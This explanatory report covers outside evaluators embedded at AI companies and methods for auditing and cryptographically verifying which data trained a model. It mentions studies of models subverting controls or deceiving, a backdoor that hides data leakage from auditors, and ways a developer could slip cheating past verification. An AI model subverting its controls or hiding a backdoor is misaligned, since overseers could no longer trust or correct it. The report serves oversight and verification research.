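In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He said their role would include assessing "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun doing this with a team from METR. It is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

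Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's published conclusions, a power METR had objected to in March. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's six evaluators use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

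OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the general description OpenAI had given them of what they might see. Depending on what each assessment needs, evaluators receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, saved versions of models, and training and evaluation data. Each organisation has its own question to answer, but none of these questions is whether a particular safety dataset does what OpenAI claims.

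Apollo Research's assignment with OpenAI comes closest to independent verification of unreleased safety-training data. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. One of the study's four parts is about whether training gives models an incentive to do so. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo relevant training data, records of training interventions, selected models, and the computing power to test them.

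METR's first assessment at OpenAI examines misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. METR's evaluators can decide what to prioritise within that run and read samples of the model's attempts at training tasks. These samples could show what behaviour the training rewarded, but they come from one run and may include little of the data used to teach refusals.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about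 access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

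| Arrangement | Subject | Relevant training material | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risk assessments | Employee-like access | Redactions but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Subversion of controls during training, testing and internal use | Relevant training data, intervention records and selected checkpoints | Redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
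| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | Quality of internal alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs | Redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
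| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal states | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites.

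A developer may first try a new training data mixture on an internal model, and perhaps compare that model with one trained without the safety examples. Under Transluce's restriction on internal-only models, an evaluator could see this comparison but could not publish it.

### Statements that need an attestation

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information based on its evaluators' discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

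Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a set of refusal examples dropped out of the mixture halfway through a training run. If OpenAI confirms this, Apollo could publish it. Otherwise, Apollo could check the training records and publish what it finds, subject to redaction. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement and the agreement doesn't cover the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and that Apollo's conclusions are weaker as a result.

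The rule is defensible. An engineer may misremember, or know about only one of several runs, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every remark its employees make. A formal attestation, unlike a casual conversation, also puts OpenAI on record. METR's experience in 2025 supports some caution about unverified statements, since Anthropic's first answer about its own training turned out to be doubtful.

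The rule gives OpenAI some control over one of the few sources that can contradict it. This does less harm where evaluators can inspect the data themselves, because they can then prove a claim about its contents without the company's help. It does more harm to findings about decisions and motives. For example, if an employee said that the company chose a mixing ratio because a higher one hurt sales, there might be no document to prove it.

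### Auditing a safety mixture

Suppose Heron's developer lets an auditor check its claims about SafeMix. The auditor would first freeze the dataset so that the developer couldn't clean it up during the audit. A simple way is to compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The frozen material should include the pool of examples before filtering, the sampling code and the exact version of the harm classifier, because the auditor can't tell from the final file alone what the developer rejected or why.

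Next, the auditor would trace the files to the training run. The files' hashes should match those in the run's logs, and the sampling code, run with the logged random seed, should choose the same examples in the same order. The number of training steps should also match the developer's account. Two passes over 10,000 examples, with 64 examples in each step, would take about 313 steps. If the log shows 400, the model processed about 5,600 examples that the developer hasn't accounted for. The auditor would also need a list of all later training, since Heron may have learned to refuse from that training instead. The developer controls the logs, so these checks catch mistakes more reliably than fraud. A cryptographic commitment made during training would be harder to falsify.

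The third step is to read a random sample, which the auditor must draw. If n randomly chosen examples contain no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the dataset is faulty. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's 89,642 safety examples, finding no faults in a sample of 1,000 would mean that up to about 270 examples could still be faulty. If only 20 examples contained weapons information, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 80% of the time. Random sampling can therefore support the claim that most of the responses are sound refusals, but not the claim that SafeMix contains no weapons information.

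To look for rare examples, the auditor would relabel the whole pool with a second classifier and have people check what it flags. Using two classifiers also gives a way to estimate how many examples both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they have caught, marked and released. If the developer's classifier finds A harmful examples, the auditor's finds B, and C of these are the same, then

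estimated total = A × B / C

If the developer's classifier finds 80 harmful examples in the unfiltered pool, the auditor's finds 70, and 56 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. Together the classifiers find 94, so about six remain undiscovered, and about 20 get past the developer's filter. The formula assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors. Lee and colleagues found that classifiers often miss the same answers. When that happens, the overlap is larger than it would be with independent errors and the estimate is too low, so an auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum.

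The last step, retraining without the safety data, tests the effect claim. The auditor or the developer would start from the version of Heron saved just before SafeMix entered the training and train two copies of it, one with SafeMix and one with an equal amount of ordinary training data. They would need to repeat each run with several random seeds, and a grader that the developer had not used in training should judge the answers. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of two safety-training methods at OpenAI shows that a large company can train matched models of this kind. If a full-sized comparison costs too much, the auditor could use a smaller model, though the effect might differ at full size.

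METR does not describe any of these five steps in its October 2025 review or its March 2026 review. It set out to assess whether Anthropic's arguments about sabotage supported their conclusions, and it could do that without auditing a dataset. Its November 2026 report concerned the pace of research. The closest examples cover parts of the work:

| Audit step | Claim it tests | Closest published example |
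|---|---|---|
| Fix the dataset | Provenance | Apollo Research and OpenAI shared datasets in their 2025 anti-scheming project |
| Trace it to the run | Provenance | Anthropic rechecked how it had trained Opus 4 after a question from METR |
| Read a random sample | Content | METR received sample data from alignment tests, but does not mention samples of training data |
| Relabel with a second classifier | Content | Anthropic scanned its own training environments, and METR assessed its account of the results |
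| Retrain without the data | Effect | Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models before and after anti-scheming training |

The new agreements might allow more. With training data, intervention records and checkpoints, Apollo could carry out the first four steps on any safety mixture that OpenAI included. But OpenAI's promise covers only *relevant* training data, and if the company decides what is relevant, even a random sample would represent only the data it chose to show. METR's access at Anthropic looks broad enough for the same work, but METR would still need the staff to do it and Anthropic's agreement to publish enough of the results for outsiders to understand them.

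### Objections to embedded evaluation

Some critics doubt that evaluators who work so closely with a company can be independent of it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were bound by the rules for accountants. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

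Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't cancel its supervision, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would not depend on an invitation, but they may not cover training data.

METR has some answers to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It took no payment for its recent assessment, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, including that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. These conclusions show that METR can disagree with the company in public, but social ties might still make it gentler when the evidence is ambiguous, as much of it was in METR's November report.

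The main complaint about OpenAI is that it has not given outsiders the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also considers the promise unmet, although he welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators. But OpenAI has called the pilot a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027.

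Before the pilot began, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that partial access would not be enough. It pointed out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models might act against users or whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Apollo could say this publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work. That right keeps readers from mistaking an inconclusive result for a reassuring one, though it doesn't give Apollo any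 more data.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that publishes standards for outside evaluation, has tried to make such disclosures routine. Its AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions evaluators should work under, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare how much access each had before deciding how much to trust its findings.

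Access is also of limited use without good methods. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports. Much of METR's 2025 work would be hard to repeat because it depended on private conversations and on answers that remain unpublished. With a frozen dataset, however, a second evaluator could relabel the same copy of SafeMix a year later using a better classifier, without having to trust the first evaluator's judgement.

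## Proving what data was used without publishing it

An embedded evaluator who audits safety-training data has to trust records that the developer controls, and the public has to trust the evaluator. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust with evidence that is much harder to fake. They work best for provenance claims, and researchers have mostly tested them on models far smaller than commercial ones.

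### Committing to the files

A developer can begin by publishing a hash of the dataset, the sampling code and the harm classifier before training starts. It is impractical to find a second file with the same hash, so an auditor who later sees SafeMix can check that it is the version hashed before training. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment, because it ties the publisher to one version of a file without revealing the contents.

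A plain hash can give away short or predictable text, since anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Adding random characters to each example before hashing prevents this. The developer can also arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines them in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The developer then needs to publish only the root. To show that one example belongs to a set the size of Olmo 3's 89,642 safety examples, the developer would reveal that example and 17 hashes, but none of the other text.

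The developer needs to commit to the classifier as well as the data. Otherwise, if the data failed a check, the developer could retrain the classifier until everything passed, then present the new version as the original.

None of this shows that a model was trained on the files. The developer could publish the hash of SafeMix and train Heron on something else, or on SafeMix together with a second dataset that it never mentions. It could also commit to ten versions of SafeMix and later reveal only the cleanest. A commitment shows that a file existed by a certain date, but showing that the developer used it requires evidence from the training run.

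### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the name Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Their own procedure relies on statistical tests, and they do not claim that it is provably secure. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every training example, joins the hashes to a random number, and hashes the result. This gives the seed for the run, which fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples.
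2. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
3. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that the starting parameters and the order follow from it.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it.
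5. The verifier re-runs selected segments from their opening checkpoints and compares the results with the closing ones.

Deriving the seed from the data prevents one form of fraud. Otherwise, someone with a finished model could design fake examples that push the parameters step by step until the training run ends at that model. Designing each example requires knowing the parameters at the point when it is used. Changing even one character of an example changes the seed, which changes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the design fails.

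The memorisation test uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues calculate

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

On average, this measure is highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on d, and it fades afterwards. Testing 1% of the examples in each segment is enough to see the pattern. Together with the check on the seed, this takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Re-running segments takes additional compute and requires suitable hardware. A re-run never matches exactly because of small numerical differences, so the verifier accepts a gap that is small compared with how far the parameters moved during the segment.

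Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of fraud on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and confirmed the memorisation pattern on public models with up to a billion parameters.

| Form of cheating | What the verifier sees | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs to hide the data behind the second | A jump in the parameters; memorisation of earlier data stops abruptly | Yes |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | No memorisation of the declared data | Yes |
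| Skipping some of the declared data | Weaker memorisation, which a re-run can confirm | Yes, even for small shares |
| Adding undeclared data through much of the run | Re-runs of random segments end in the wrong place | Very likely |
| Adding a modest amount of data in a few segments | Nothing unusual, unless a re-run happens to cover one of them | Usually not |
| Making small edits to the parameters, for example to insert a backdoor | Nothing unusual | No |

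The undetected cases matter for safety data because an undeclared set of 1,000 refusals would be a small addition to a run of several billion tokens, and the developer could put all of it in one segment. The memorisation test can't find it, because the verifier doesn't have those refusals to test. The pattern also appears weaker late in training, as the learning rate shrinks, and developers usually fine-tune at low learning rates too. The method can't verify reinforcement learning at all, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance and so can't derive the seed from it.

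A short fine-tuning run, like the 313-step example in the audit of SafeMix, takes so little compute compared with pre-training that a verifier could re-run all of it. This would leave little room for the developer to hide extra training examples. But the verifier would have to take the starting model as given, and that model might already have learned to refuse from data that the developer never declared.

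The verifier in this procedure sees the private data, the code and the parameters, so the developer has to trust the verifier with them and the public has to trust the verifier's report. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies this idea to treaties by having the developer send its full transcript to a mutually trusted data centre, which re-runs parts of the training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also proposes a data centre that both parties have verified and that can run computations without exposing private inputs.

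### How many segments to re-run

Re-running a large training run in full is too expensive, so the verifier chooses segments at random. If a share f of the segments is false, k random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 100 checks | With 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
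|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

Spot-checks are therefore likely to expose a developer that fabricated much of a run, but they will often miss something small. For example, 300 checks would miss undeclared data in one segment out of 10,000 about 97% of the time.

The formula also holds only if the developer can't predict the checks. A developer that could predict them would train honestly only on the segments it expected the verifier to choose. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer record a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. The verifier then chooses segments using a number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

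Secret retries would also weaken the test. If a false run has a 5% chance of escaping detection, a developer that can fail in private and try again has about an even chance of passing a false run within 14 attempts. SciCheck's ledger records every submitted attempt and its verdict.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for a check that takes less computation than re-running the training. They recorded statistics about each training step, such as the size of the adjustment, and compared them with those from an honest run. This comparison clearly revealed strong tampering. But when a cheat fabricated a run by copying genuine statistics, none of the detectors they tried could tell it from an honest one, and only re-running exposed it. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the network once, mainly because the verifier trained a reference copy. Their networks had at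 most 500,000 parameters, and the same approach would be impractical for a large language model.

### Recording evidence during training

A verifier who checks a run afterwards needs many large checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that instead collects the evidence during training. After every update, it records fingerprints of the data batch, the parameters and the optimiser's internal state. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can alter an entry without breaking the chain. The software also re-runs about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, as training proceeds.

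Fingerprinting billions of parameters at every training step would normally be slow. Liu and Sharma first use a fixed projection to reduce the parameters to a much smaller set of numbers, which someone cheating would find hard to keep unchanged. On their largest model, with 2.02 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Their method almost always detected substituted, added and removed data when the amount was at least what earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data.

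Outsiders can use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. Undeclared data stays private, although outsiders can see from the record that the developer used some. The check would help with the undeclared refusals that the memorisation test misses. It is less useful for ruling out weapons information, because it compares fingerprints of exact text and would miss a paraphrase.

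The weak point is the program that writes the record. It runs on the trainer's own machines, with its code disguised to make tampering harder. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify the program, but a large AI company with full control of its hardware would be well placed to do so.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Heron's developer would commit to SafeMix, the starting model and Heron, then prove that training the starting model on SafeMix with an agreed program produces Heron. Software turns every calculation in the training run into equations. The developer produces a short proof that it has values that satisfy all the equations, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the values. A developer that had used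 different data would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

Such a proof takes a lot of computation because it must cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how to adjust the parameters, and the adjustment itself at every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system, Kaizen, that takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 313 steps would take more than three days, and Heron would be far larger than VGG-11. Liu and Sharma mention a system that proves an update in under a second, but for a network of only 10 million parameters.

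LoRA changes few parameters, which makes fine-tuning easier to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents proofs that cover a whole LoRA run, including the predictions, adjustments and updates, on models with up to 13 billion parameters, without disclosing the model or the training data. Its developers still want to reduce the proving time and hardware requirements.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about the data. The developer commits to a dataset and a policy, which can include quotas. It can't produce a valid proof if it uses an example the policy excludes, skips an update or breaks a quota. The auditor sees hashes, totals and confirmation that the training followed the policy. Quotas might also cover the mixing ratio, so a developer could prove that 10% of its mixture was safety examples without showing any of them.

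Proving one property of the training can take much less work than proving every step. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi et al., 2026) does this for differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals very little about any single training example. The paper's training method uses the fact that confirming a solution is close to the best possible is easier than finding it. For a simple classifier on a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, verification took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The method works for a class of well-behaved mathematical problems that doesn't include training a language model.

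Bell and colleagues also proved that testing from outside can't establish such a guarantee. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that reveals the training data only to someone with a secret digital signature. An auditor without the signature could query the model indefinitely and see nothing wrong.

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves how a finished model scores on a test without proving any of the training steps, although its name refers to proof of training. The developer must commit to the model before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't tune the model to the questions. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations and using texts of 512 tokens. An auditor could use this for an outcome claim, such as one about the probability the model assigns to a set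 of refusals. The proof would provide no evidence about which data taught the model to refuse.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory, protected even from the machine's owner, and sign a statement identifying the program they loaded. Engineers call the isolated area a trusted execution environment and the signed statement an attestation. Nvidia's H100 chips, which many companies use for AI, support both.

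Heron's developer and an auditor could agree on a program that checks SafeMix against its published hash, trains the model, and signs the hashes of the data, the code and the result. The program could also run the auditor's own classifier on every example and release only the number of examples flagged, without showing the auditor any of them.

Ordinary attestations often fall short of this. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) points out that they usually cover the program's initial state and leave out the dataset, so they are hard to connect to the finished model. Attackers have also found many ways to extract secrets from these environments, and anyone who steals a signing key can forge attestations.

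At every processing stage, the ExclaveFL system signs a record linking the hashes of the input, code and output. An auditor can follow these records from the raw data through the filter to the trained model. Software never has access to the signing keys, so the records stay reliable even if someone reads everything else in memory. This suits safety data because the developer runs the machine and already knows what the data contains. An auditor who wanted to hide a classifier from the developer would still need an environment that keeps its contents confidential.

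Guo and colleagues built ExclaveFL for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. The full design needs small changes to the chip makers' firmware, so they measured a version with slightly weaker security on existing AMD processors. That version slowed training by less than 12%, far less than any zero-knowledge proof would.

Outsiders who rely on secure hardware have to trust its manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says that this kind of attestation works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer could also train Heron inside the secure environment and then fine-tune it again somewhere else. The hash of the parameters would no longer match, but customers who use Heron through an API can't compute it.

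### Proving which model gave an answer

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this last problem. The provider commits to a model's parameters and then, for each response, produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model generated it. An evaluator who had tested Heron could use such proofs to confirm that customers were getting the same model.

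Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one H100, the system proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Proving needed about 72 times as much work per GPU as ordinary use of the model, or 94 times under the heaviest load. Anthropic verified the protocol with the proof assistant Lean but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

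Song, an independent researcher, objects that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while providers serve models that use floating-point arithmetic. The two can give different answers, and when they do, an honest provider can't produce a proof. Song's alternative commits to the model as the provider runs it and spot-checks parts of the calculation. Allowing for a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts, it needs 315 samples to catch one that falsifies half of the work and 2,073 to catch one that falsifies a tenth.

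Neither system proves anything about training. FlashProve and a proof that SafeMix produced the committed model could together link the dataset to an individual answer, but the training proof remains the harder part. If proving a training run also took 72 times as much work as the run itself, a month-long run would take six years to prove on the same hardware.

| Method | What a successful check supports | Reported test | Reported cost | What outsiders must trust |
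|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data (2023) | Provenance | Up to 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus re-runs | A verifier who sees the data |
| SciCheck (2026) | Provenance | Up to 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | An honest verifier |
| Training Witnesses (2026) | Provenance | Up to 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time | A program on the trainer's machines |
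| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Outcome, as a test score | Up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations | The cryptography |
| ExclaveFL (2026) | Provenance, including filtering steps | Federated training on AMD processors | Under 12% slower | The chip maker |
| FlashProve (2026) | Which model gave an answer | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times ordinary use, per GPU | The cryptography and its implementation |

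### What a valid proof leaves open

Claims about what a dataset contains are hard to verify even when every proof succeeds. A developer could prove that a committed classifier passed every example in SafeMix. But if the unfiltered pool contained 200 examples with weapons information and the classifier caught 95% of them, ten would remain in the dataset and the proof would still be valid. Outsiders couldn't find those ten by reading the data, because the proof hides the examples.

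The auditor's own classifier might flag some of them, but even a perfect harm classifier would not flag the data that made Bakman and colleagues' models careless with privacy, because that data was sensible advice about sharing data.

Proving which data was used doesn't prove what effect it had. To show the effect, the developer would also have to prove a comparison run without the safety examples, and the auditor would have to choose the test after both models were fixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related check in which the verifier replaces a component, such as the training data, and sees whether the result changes as expected. Each additional run adds to the cost of training and proving.

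A developer could still bias the comparison through its choice of random seed. The procedure of Choi and colleagues lets developers add their own random number to the seed so that they can repeat experiments, and SciCheck records only the runs a developer submits. Heron's developer could train twenty pairs of models in private, with and without SafeMix, and submit the pair with the largest gap, and every proof about that pair would be valid. If SafeMix had no effect and the gaps varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the largest of the twenty would average more than 10 points in SafeMix's favour, close to the 12 the developer claims. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the random numbers after the developer has committed to the data.
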